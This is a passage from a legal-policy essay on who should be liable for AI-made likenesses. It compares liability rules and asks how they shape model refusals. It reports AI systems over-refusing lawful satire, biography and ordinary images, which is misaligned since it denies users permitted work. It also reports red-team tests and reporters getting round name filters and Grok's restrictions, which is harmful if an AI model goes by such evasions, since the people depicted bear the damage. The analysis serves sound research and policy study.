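A court would first have to accept that software is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* defines a product as "tangible personal property", which does not obviously include a model. The European Union has extended its product liability rules to software, and some American courts have moved toward treating software as a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports that the Florida court in the Character.AI case let a strict liability claim over the chatbot's design proceed.

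The victim would then have to show a defect. Under the usual risk-utility test, a design is defective if it lacks a safety measure that would have been worth its cost. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue that an AI tool fails this test if people can use it to make sexual deepfakes of real people instantly, anonymously and untraceably.

They propose two safeguards. One is traceability, which could combine a hidden watermark in the file with registered accounts that identify its creator. The video company Synthesia already does something similar. After people used its avatars to spread misinformation, it added watermarks that record where and how each video was made, and it keeps a record of every video. The other is to keep identifiable people out of sexual images. A company could let users make sexual images from written prompts but not from uploaded photographs.

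A company that adopted reasonable safeguards would owe nothing even if someone still harmed a victim. Without them, it would owe a duty of care to everyone it could foresee being hurt, including people who had never used its product. The article compares a company without reasonable safeguards to a person who leaves a loaded gun in a playground and is responsible even though a child pulls the trigger.

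The victim could claim compensation for her harm or ask for the company's profits. The article suggests measuring those profits as either the money the company saved by leaving out the safeguards or everything it earned from the unsafe product. Ashley St. Clair's suit over Grok also includes a claim for unjust enrichment, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026).

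One objection to the proposal is that product law rarely compensates humiliation without a physical injury. Courts set that limit partly because an accident can upset an unlimited number of people. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues answer this well by arguing that a deepfake has a definite victim, the person it shows. The woman in Case C is easy to distinguish from everyone else who finds the picture disturbing.

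The article treats companies that develop models and companies that deploy them as one group, but most of its safeguards work only in a running service. An app operator can register accounts, keep records and refuse uploads, but a developer that publishes its model's weights never sees the accounts or the uploads. People who download the model can also often remove the code that adds the developer's watermark.

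The article suggests that such a developer could meet its duty by publishing the model under a licence that forbids removing the safeguards. Someone who intends to run a nudification app will ignore the licence, so it would protect the developer from lawsuits without making the victim any safer. The article adds that the person who removed the safeguards might be liable instead, but that person may be as hard to find as any other anonymous user.

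Traceability helps only if the user fears being identified, so it also depends partly on the user liability that the article treats as futile. A schoolboy may well fear that his classmates and parents will find out. But the man in Case C sent the picture to people who knew him, so a record of his identity would have changed nothing. The article says that a sexual deepfake should be traceable, should not show an identifiable person, "or possibly both". If traceability alone were enough, the app he used could lawfully have made the image.

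Blocking uploads would have stopped him, since his colleague was presumably not in the model's training data. It would not protect a famous actress whose name and face are in that data. To protect her, a company would also have to block her name or check whether the generated image resembled her.

The proposal does little for the singer or the senator. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues confine their main argument to sexual images and concede that political deepfakes raise different free speech problems. They also doubt that a court would find a duty of care in political cases, because "harm to democracy" has no particular victim. Taking all the profits from an unsafe product would be far too severe if the product is a general-purpose model, because most of its income has nothing to do with fake nudes. It would be fairer to take only what the missing safeguards would have cost.

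The manufacturer theory is therefore convincing for a company like xAI, which both built its model and ran the service that altered people's photographs. It is much weaker for a developer whose model someone else retrained and put into an app.

### How a Beijing court divided responsibility

In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court had to allocate responsibility among five companies for one AI voice. According to China IP Law Update's *China's Beijing Internet Court Recognizes Personality Rights in Generative AI Case* (2024), a voice actor named Yin had made recordings for a media company, which owned the copyright in them and let a software company use them. The software company turned them into a text-to-speech product and sold it on a cloud platform. An app operator obtained the product through a reseller and offered it to the public. Yin found out after a friend noticed the voice in other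 people's videos.

The judges compared the voices in court and found the AI voice highly consistent with Yin's in timbre, intonation and pronunciation. They also held that owning the recordings did not entitle the media company to license an AI version of Yin's voice.

| Company | Its defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Media company | It owned the recordings and had signed agreements | Paid damages jointly with the software company |
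| Software company | It had permission from the media company | Paid damages and apologised |
| App operator | It bought the product through normal channels | Apologised but paid nothing |
| Cloud platform | It only provided the platform | Paid nothing |
| Reseller | It neither made nor used the voice | Paid nothing |

Yin had asked for 600,000 yuan and received 250,000, or about $35,000. According to a summary by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the app operator did not have to contribute because it had paid a reasonable price and reasonably believed that the product was authorised. The operator still had to apologise because it had infringed Yin's rights. The judges did not need to order either company to stop, since both had already withdrawn their products.

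Nobody appealed the ruling, according to *China's first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* (ciplawyer.cn, 2024). *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (China IP Law Update, 2025) reports that the court later chose the ruling as a "typical" case. This makes it a model for other judges.

The ruling is most useful for separating correcting a violation from paying damages for it. It can be fair to make a company stop selling someone's voice even if it acted innocently and owes no damages. The two companies that had to pay were the ones that could most easily have asked Yin for permission. But the software company was working with one known person's recordings, so the case does not show that a developer should pay if its general-purpose model imitates someone the developer never singled out.

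In a later Chinese case over an AI voice, the court found no violation of personality rights, so it never reached the question of who should pay. Marks & Clerk's *China new ruling on non-infringement of personality rights by AI voice* criticises the ruling for requiring that the general public recognise the voice, which few voice actors could show, and for letting companies use technical confidentiality to avoid the burden of proof. A fault-based rule gives victims little protection if only the company holds the evidence and can keep it secret.

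### Four rules compared

Lawmakers could combine any of four rules with the user's own liability:

- **Strict developer liability.** The developer pays for every unauthorised replica that unlawfully harms someone, however careful it was.
- **Negligence.** A developer or operator pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.
- **Liability only for dedicated replica tools.** Companies that supply general-purpose products pay nothing.
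- **Notice-based duties.** A company pays if it fails to act after a valid complaint.

| Rule | Case A: the singer | Case B: the senator | Case C: the former colleague | Case D: the radio host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict developer liability | The developer pays for an advertisement it knew nothing about | The developer owes nothing if the clip is lawful, but bears the risk that a court disagrees | The developer pays, even if somebody else altered its model | The company pays if the law protects a recognisable voice without asking whether anyone meant to copy it |
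| Negligence | The operator pays if it skipped a reasonable consent check | The companies should owe nothing | The operator pays if it had no reasonable filter, and the developer may pay too | The company pays if it ignored signs that it was copying him |
| Dedicated tools only | The operator of a general voice app owes nothing | The companies owe nothing | The operator pays only if the rule covers tools that depict anyone a user uploads | The company pays only if it built or marketed the voice as his |
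| Notice-based duties | The operator pays if it keeps serving the drinks company after the singer's letter | A complaint may remove a lawful clip | The complaint usually comes too late | The company must weigh his complaint against the actor's right to sell a natural voice |

Strict liability gives a developer a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and the victim doesn't have to prove which precaution the developer failed to take. The economic objection is that the developer would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. A political joke may be valuable to thousands of viewers but earn the developer a few cents. A developer that must pay for all the harm when it misjudges such a joke will therefore block too much speech.

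Minnesota has adopted something close to strict liability for one kind of harm. The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology*, which took effect on 1 August 2026, bars anyone who "owns or controls" an app, website or other service from letting users make realistic images that add an intimate body part to a picture of an identifiable person. The text does not require the owner to know about a particular image. The penalty can reach $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person depicted can recover up to three times their actual damages, including for mental anguish.

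The law exempts services that require technical skill from the user. That should protect an ordinary photo editor, in which someone would have to paint the body by hand. It may also protect the developer of a model that only an expert can adapt, while leaving the operator of a one-click app liable. The law leaves Section 230 unchanged, so an operator could still argue that the user created the image.

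xAI challenged the law on free speech grounds. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it in September, partly because the company had waited too long to sue. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that xAI had told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared fines. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The judges gave no reasons, so their order does not reveal whether they object to strict liability or to the ban itself.

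Negligence is more flexible. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a comparison: a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that a consent check costs an operator $3 per cloned voice, including the lawful customers who give up. One clone in 2,500 would otherwise lead to an unauthorised advertisement that does $25,000 of harm. P × L is then $10, so the operator should run the check.

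Now suppose that staff could review each political clip for $1, and that one clip in 100,000 does $25,000 of harm. P × L is then 25 cents per clip, less than the cost of review even before counting the lawful jokes that reviewers would block by mistake. An operator that skipped this review would not be negligent. But nobody knows the real figures, and a victim would need expert witnesses to argue about them.

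A rule limited to dedicated replica tools avoids most of that argument and does not cover general-purpose models. However, a company could stop marketing its tool for making replicas while its customers keep using it that way. The definition of a dedicated tool also matters in Case C, because a nudification app accepts a photograph of anyone, and its operator could say that it does not target any particular person. A sensible rule would cover a tool whose main function is to make sexual images of any real person whose photograph a user uploads.

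Notice-based duties require little guesswork because they apply when a company knows about a specific problem. They are also familiar, and Fenwick's *Navigating AI Liability Under the Revised NO FAKES Act* (2026) says some platforms may adopt a notice procedure even if the bill fails. But a notice can only limit the damage from a private sexual image, because the victim usually learns about it after other people have seen it.

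### A layered rule

No single rule suits all four cases. The best arrangement would leave the user primarily liable and give each company duties that match what it knows and controls:

1. A user who unlawfully publishes a replica pays for the harm, with full free speech defences.
2. The maker of a dedicated replica tool pays if it lacks consent from the people it offers. A company that runs a nudification service pays for the images its service makes.
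3. The operator of a general-purpose app must check consent before it clones a voice, take reasonable steps to block sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and stop serving a customer for a use that it knows to be unlawful. If it fails, it pays for the harm that it could have prevented.
4. A general-purpose developer must take reasonable precautions against sexual images before releasing its model. It does not pay for what others do after removing them, unless it promoted that use.

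A company that is both developer and operator would have both sets of duties. A victim could collect her full loss from any company that had breached its duty, because she should not go uncompensated when the user has no money. The company could then recover a fair share from the user. As in the Beijing case, an innocent company might have to stop selling someone's voice but owe no damages. A company that claims to have been careful should have to show the court its records, under seal if they contain trade secrets.

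In Case A, the drinks company would pay, as would the operator if it had skipped the consent check, but the developer would owe nothing. In Case B, only the user could be liable, and the satire defence should protect him. In Case C, the man and the app's operator would both be liable. The developer would share liability only if it had released the model without reasonable precautions and that failure had contributed to the image. In Case D, the company would have to pay the host if it had set out to copy him or later used the resemblance to sell the voice, but not merely because he had complained.

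This approach is more complicated than making one party pay for everything. Fixed duties also go out of date, though a regulator could update the list of accepted checks, as regulators do for safety equipment. Small operators may struggle to meet these duties, but one that cannot afford to ask whether a speaker agreed should not sell voice clones.

This allocation would change if most sexual fakes came from open-weight models running on people's own computers, because duties on app operators would not reach them. The case for stricter duties on developers before release would then depend on how hard their precautions are to undo. Suing a developer would achieve little if a hobbyist could remove the precautions in an afternoon, but a developer that omitted them would deserve much more of the blame if removing them took a specialist team several months.

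If cloned voices routinely passed consent checks, operators should not have to pay for those checks, and lawmakers would need to rely more on people complaining quickly and on tracing users. If operators could reliably identify users and recover money from them, there would be less reason to make companies pay for the harm their customers cause.

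## How liability rules change what models refuse

A company that may have to pay for unlawful replicas can buy insurance, check its customers more carefully, or decline to make the replicas. Declining is often the cheapest choice. A refusal occurs when a model or app does not produce what the user asked for, whether because of its training, a filter or an account rule. Over-refusal means refusing a request that was lawful and harmless. Much of the harm from over-refusal falls on satirists, biographers and people who happen to look like someone famous, and they are not parties to the case when a singer sues an app.

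### Where a refusal can happen

A developer can first intervene during training, by filtering the data or teaching the model to decline requests. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), for example, describes an effort to filter out the most explicit images before training an image model. If a developer removes an actress's photographs from the data, even a studio with her signed licence cannot use the model to depict her.

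A name filter checks a request against a list of names. With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT also rewrote requests to remove famous names, so "Lebron James as a jockey" became "a professional basketball player as a jockey". Filtering by name is easy, but it misses people whom the user describes without naming, and OpenAI's testers found that indirect descriptions sometimes worked. It also can't distinguish between purposes, because requests for a joke, a campaign smear and a school project can all name the same senator.

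Face or voice matching can catch a likeness even when the user doesn't name the person, because it compares an uploaded or generated face with stored measurements of known people. It works only for people whose measurements are stored, which excludes the former colleague in Case C. Covering everyone like her would mean collecting biometric data on the whole population. Matching also catches lookalikes, so Barbara Reynolds, the secretary who resembled Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis, might be unable to make a picture of herself.

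The simplest consent check is a box to tick. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains that users of its video app Sora could animate photographs of friends and family after attesting that those people had agreed. The company can blame a user who falsely claims consent, but the box does not prevent false claims. A stronger check is enrolment, in which the person records their own face and voice, then chooses who may use them. Someone who lets a friend put her in a birthday video has not agreed to appear in an advertisement, so Sora also let enrolled people see every video of themselves, including other users' drafts, and withdraw access.

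Consent checks have the opposite problem and block too much satire. The senator in Case B will never enrol to let strangers show her auctioning her vote, so an app that requires her consent will always block the clip, although the law probably does not require it to.

Finally, the company can have another model check the finished picture or video. That model can recognise nudity whatever the user typed, but it has no access to the caption the user will add, who will receive the image or video, or the licence a studio has on file.

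Companies usually combine these methods because each misses different things. OpenAI's *System Card* (April 2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a test using 3,112 prompts designed to elicit forbidden images of all kinds. The model produced 685 such images. The check on finished images caught 87.3% of them, the check on prompts caught 77.2%, and the two together caught 96.1%. When the model reasoned before drawing, it produced forbidden images 6.7% of the time instead of 22%, but the two checks together caught only 87.5% of those.

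### When refusing pays

A simple model, which is only an illustration, shows how liability affects the decision to refuse. A company interested only in money should refuse a request when

p × q × L > v

Here p is the chance that the output is actionable, meaning that the person depicted has a valid legal claim over it, and q is the chance that an actionable output leads to a successful claim against this company. L is the damages, and v is what the company gains by answering.

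Suppose v is $0.05 and L is $25,000, the amount the NO FAKES bill sets for a company that publishes an unauthorised replica. Refusing is then more profitable once p × q exceeds 2 in a million. The threshold is about 67 in a million at California's minimum award of $750, and 0.1 in a million at the $500,000 maximum penalty in Minnesota's nudification law. If only users are liable, q is zero, so p × q never reaches the threshold.

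These thresholds are easy to cross. Suppose that 1% of requests for a certain singer's voice are actionable. If each lost claim costs the company $25,000, it does better to refuse all requests for that voice when it expects to lose a claim over more than one in 5,000 of the actionable clips. If each lost claim costs $750, the threshold is one in 150.

The formula also produces higher expected damages for famous people, because both q and L are higher for a film star than for the woman in Case C. A company guided only by expected damages would protect the film star first, unless a statute gave private people a substantial fixed award.

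The formula leaves out the cost of defending lawsuits that the company would win, and that cost makes refusal even more attractive. It also leaves out the customers who cancel after too many refusals, and losing them makes refusal less attractive.

### The arithmetic of a filter

A company that wants to refuse only the risky requests needs a filter, and even a good filter makes many mistakes when most requests are lawful. If 1% of 1,000,000 requests to depict real people are actionable, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the lawful ones would block 9,500 actionable requests and 49,500 lawful ones.

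| | Requests | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Lawful | 990,000 | 49,500 | 940,500 |

About five of every six refusals are mistakes, because lawful requests outnumber actionable ones by 99 to 1.

The company may still be pleased with this filter. If one actionable output in 5,000 costs it $25,000, each costs $5 on average, so blocking 9,500 of them saves $47,500. The 59,000 refusals cost it $2,950 in lost business, at five cents each. The company's accounts don't include the loss to the 49,500 lawful users who couldn't say or make what they wanted.

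OpenAI's tests suggest that the 5% error rate is plausible for difficult requests but an overestimate for ordinary ones. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports results for the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT that March. On prompts from testers trying to defeat the safeguards, the filters wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. Letting the chat model refuse as well reduced the rate of forbidden outputs from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals to 14.4%. On prompts meant to reflect everyday use, wrongful refusals were only 0.7% even with both safeguards. At that rate, the imaginary filter would block 6,930 lawful requests, fewer than the 9,500 unlawful ones it stops.

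These tests covered every kind of forbidden image, not only likenesses. They counted a refusal as wrong only if OpenAI's policy allowed the request. If the policy bans a lawful joke about a senator, refusing it counts as correct, so a company can have a low measured rate of over-refusal and still block much protected speech.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) has the most relevant published figures for real people. In tests of sexual content that used someone's likeness, the safeguards stopped 98.4% of unsafe videos and wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless ones. This is the easiest likeness problem for a filter, because nudity is visible and is rarely legitimate when the person has not agreed. The card has no comparable test for satire, biography or advertising.

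The company's more recent image cards report less. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, 1.09% of prompts designed to produce forbidden images succeeded with the main model, compared with 1.64% for its predecessor, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a mixed category that includes compromising depictions of real people, the rate was 1.64%. Neither this card nor the one from April gives a rate for wrongful refusals, so outsiders cannot judge how much the safeguards hinder lawful users.

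### What each liability rule should produce

A company will refuse whatever most cheaply reduces its expected payments, and what that is depends on the rule.

| Liability rule | How a company can reduce what it pays | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Only users pay | It has nothing to reduce | Terms of service that forbid misuse, with few refusals |
| Strict liability for the developer or operator | Make fewer recognisable people | Bans on famous names and faces, even for lawful purposes |
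| Negligence | Show that it took reasonable care | Consent checks and enrolment, with records to prove them |
| Notice-based duties | Act on complaints | A list of blocked people, most of them with lawyers or estates |
| Liability only for dedicated replica tools | Stop designing or advertising the product for replicas | No celebrities in the menu, but a model that can still imitate them |

The NO FAKES bill combines the last two rules. Its safe harbour makes q almost zero for a general-purpose tool, so expected damages would give the developer little reason to refuse requests. However, the bill's marketing condition strongly encourages the developer to keep singers' names out of its advertisements.

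Two provisions of the U.S. Senate text also affect filtering. A company that is not an online service avoids liability if it removes a replica as soon as feasible after learning of it, which rewards a quick response to complaints. Voluntarily using a tool to remove content does not by itself count as knowledge of a violation. Without that second provision, a company might avoid looking for replicas because what it learned could make it liable.

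### OpenAI from DALL·E 3 to Sora

OpenAI has changed its rules on real people several times, which makes it the best company on which to test these predictions.

In October 2023, OpenAI tried to stop DALL·E 3 from producing images of any public figure. Besides removing names, it used refusals, a blocklist and a check on finished images. It then tested 500 prompts from early users that had seemed likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% did so, the system refused about 63%, and the rest produced images without a public figure. Strict liability should produce a ban this broad, but no such rule applied to OpenAI, which cited concerns about misinformation, consent and misrepresentation.

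OpenAI dropped the ban on 25 March 2025 and let ChatGPT depict adult public figures, subject to rules against sexual, violent and other harmful images. Any public figure could ask to be excluded. The company hoped to permit "educational, historical, satirical and political speech". Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour there, wrote in a post that BGR quotes that OpenAI also did not want to decide who was "important enough" to protect, so it let people decide for themselves.

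Liability does not easily explain the timing. Tennessee, Illinois and California all strengthened their laws on replicas between the two policies, which should have led to more refusals. The Decoder instead points to competition from companies such as xAI that restricted images less.

Liability may explain the form of the new policy better than its direction. An opt-out list is much like the list of blocked people we would expect if a company had to act only after receiving notice. It costs the company little and leaves the person depicted to request the block. In *Introducing 4o image generation*, the programmer Simon Willison wondered whether public figures would rush to opt out. The list did not help people who were unaware of it or did not know that the model could draw them.

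OpenAI's written rule was stricter for uploaded photographs. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, from July 2025, forbade editing a picture of any real person without their explicit consent. The rule did not ensure that ChatGPT would refuse such edits, because a photograph does not show whether the person in it has consented.

Sora 2, released on 30 September 2025, had nearly the opposite policy to the March image release. It was meant to block depictions of all real people except those who enrolled through a feature called cameo. The law had changed little in six months, but the product was different. Sora produced realistic video with sound, and its app had a public feed, so OpenAI was now distributing replicas as well as making them, which increased its exposure to publicity claims. Enrolment also gave OpenAI evidence of consent. Of OpenAI's policy changes, this one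 fits the liability theory best, although greater realism would also have raised concerns about fraud and reputation.

The safeguards did not stop users from generating likenesses of the actor Bryan Cranston during the invitation-only launch, although he had not opted in. He complained to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October 2025 he and the union issued a joint statement with OpenAI and several talent agencies. OpenAI expressed regret and said that it had strengthened its guardrails.

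Dead people could not enrol, but OpenAI initially let users depict them freely. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his estate considered disrespectful, including one that showed him swearing during a famous speech. On 16 October 2025, after the estate complained, OpenAI paused depictions of him. CP24's *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that there were "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but that families should ultimately have control. Representatives of other estates could ask for the same treatment.

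OpenAI began with stricter rules for the living than for the dead, even though California's minimum award for a replica in a film or recording is higher for a dead celebrity's estate than for a living person. Expected damages therefore do not explain the difference. OpenAI's next step looks like blocking after notice, although no general notice rule required it. King's estate is well known and experienced in protecting his image. The family of a less famous person might have waited longer for an answer, or never learned that it could ask.

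OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026. It attributed the decision to its priorities and the demand for computing power, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), so the closure is poor evidence that liability leads companies to withdraw products.

OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, prohibit using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This is closer to a ban on deception than to a right to control one's likeness. It would allow an obviously drawn caricature of the senator in Case B but might prohibit the realistic clip, even if the law protects the clip as satire.

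### Google and Disney

In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini, its AI assistant, from generating any images of people because historically inaccurate pictures had embarrassed the company, not because of publicity rights. When Google restored the feature that August, it still barred photorealistic images of public figures, according to an article from The Verge that Techyes reproduces.

Enforcement has been uneven. Techyes' *Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel*, another copy of a Verge article, reports that Google prohibited content involving real figures such as the president but had no official list of banned content. The reporters easily generated pictures of a second gunman at the site of President Kennedy's assassination and of Mickey Mouse flying a plane into the Twin Towers.

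Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025, partly about its image tools. Gemini later began refusing to draw Disney's characters, as Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* reports. This fits the formula well. Disney can identify infringing pictures and afford to sue, and federal copyright law allows awards of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. Disney had also just agreed to license its characters to OpenAI, so it had a market to protect.

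Some Google users have the opposite complaint. In *Nano Banana Pro in Flow* (2026), a paying customer writes that from 15 July the company's creative tool Flow refused requests for a farmer in a wheat field and a businesswoman in an office. It accepted a smiling woman on a white background but rejected one holding a notebook. Other users suspect that a filter is misclassifying invented characters as public figures. These reports show that such refusals happen, but not how often or whether fear of liability caused them.

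### Grok and the companies behind it

xAI began from a position close to "only users pay". After nearly a week of criticism over sexualised images made with its chatbot Grok, X's safety team responded on 3 January 2026 by blaming the people who had prompted it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that the team threatened those users with suspension and legal consequences but announced no change to Grok.

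The first restriction followed within days. According to TechSpot (2026), it stopped free users from requesting edits in public replies to Grok, but they could still edit images on the desktop site and in the app. On 14 January the company announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the limit applied to paying subscribers too. X also said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where such images are illegal, including the United Kingdom.

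Reporters tested the restrictions that evening. In a Verge article copied by Techyes, they say they used a free account in the separate Grok app to make revealing images of a person. Announcing that a model will refuse such requests is therefore weak evidence that it does.

The location-based block is the clearest sign that law can affect refusals, because users of the same product would get different answers depending on where they were. xAI's plan to suspend features in Minnesota is another sign. But both responses concerned laws on sexual images, not the right of publicity. Ashley St. Clair filed her lawsuit the day after the January announcement, so it cannot have caused the announcement, though the company may have expected claims like hers.

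### Voice cloning and Seedance

ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, added a "no-go voices" safeguard in early 2024 to stop users from cloning certain political candidates. Someone had recently used its technology for the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire, and elections were approaching in the United States and Britain. Because the safeguard covers only a short list of candidates, it does not protect the singer in Case A or the radio host in Case D.

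Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning companies in March 2025. At four of them, including ElevenLabs and Lovo, its researchers could clone a voice from publicly available audio just by ticking a box to confirm that they had the right to do so. This is roughly what the formula predicts if a company expects its users to be held liable, though the two voice actors sued Lovo rather than its customers.

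After the Chinese company ByteDance launched its video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, users circulated realistic clips of film stars, including one of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. Disney and other studios complained about copying. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards for both intellectual property and likenesses. Because the studios and the actors objected at the same time, it is unclear from the company's response which complaint mattered more.

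### Other reasons to refuse

Concern for reputation explains the speed of many changes better than expected damages do. OpenAI restricted King's likeness and strengthened its protection of Cranston within weeks of Sora's launch, long before either dispute could have produced a judgment. Companies also want good relations with actors, studios and record labels because they hope to license their work. Like a notice rule, concern for reputation tends to protect people whose complaints reach the newspapers.

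Laws on sexual images are a more likely cause of the refusals that protect private people than publicity law is. They carry criminal penalties or large fines, and a company can detect much of the forbidden material without knowing whether the user is joking or selling something. The risk of a publicity claim from a woman whose face has no market value adds little to that incentive. Concern about elections helps explain the early limits on politicians, but not the protection of television actors or dead civil rights leaders. Competition pushes companies to refuse less, as it may have done in March 2025.

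Publicity law therefore seems to play a modest role. It probably affects how companies handle likenesses, through opt-out lists, enrolment and careful advertising, more than whether their models can produce them. The evidence that damages alone cause refusals is much stronger for copyright and sexual-image laws, where the sums are larger or the plaintiffs more determined.

The NO FAKES bill would provide a clearer test of whether expected damages under publicity law drive refusals, because it would take effect 180 days after becoming law. If they do, developers of general-purpose models would probably not refuse more requests during those 180 days, since the safe harbour would protect them, while platforms would probably prepare to remove more content. If the developers tighten their filters anyway, concern about reputation or some other law is the more likely cause. Researchers could measure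 the change by sending each model the same lawful requests for satire, biography and news illustration before and after the effective date and counting the refusals.
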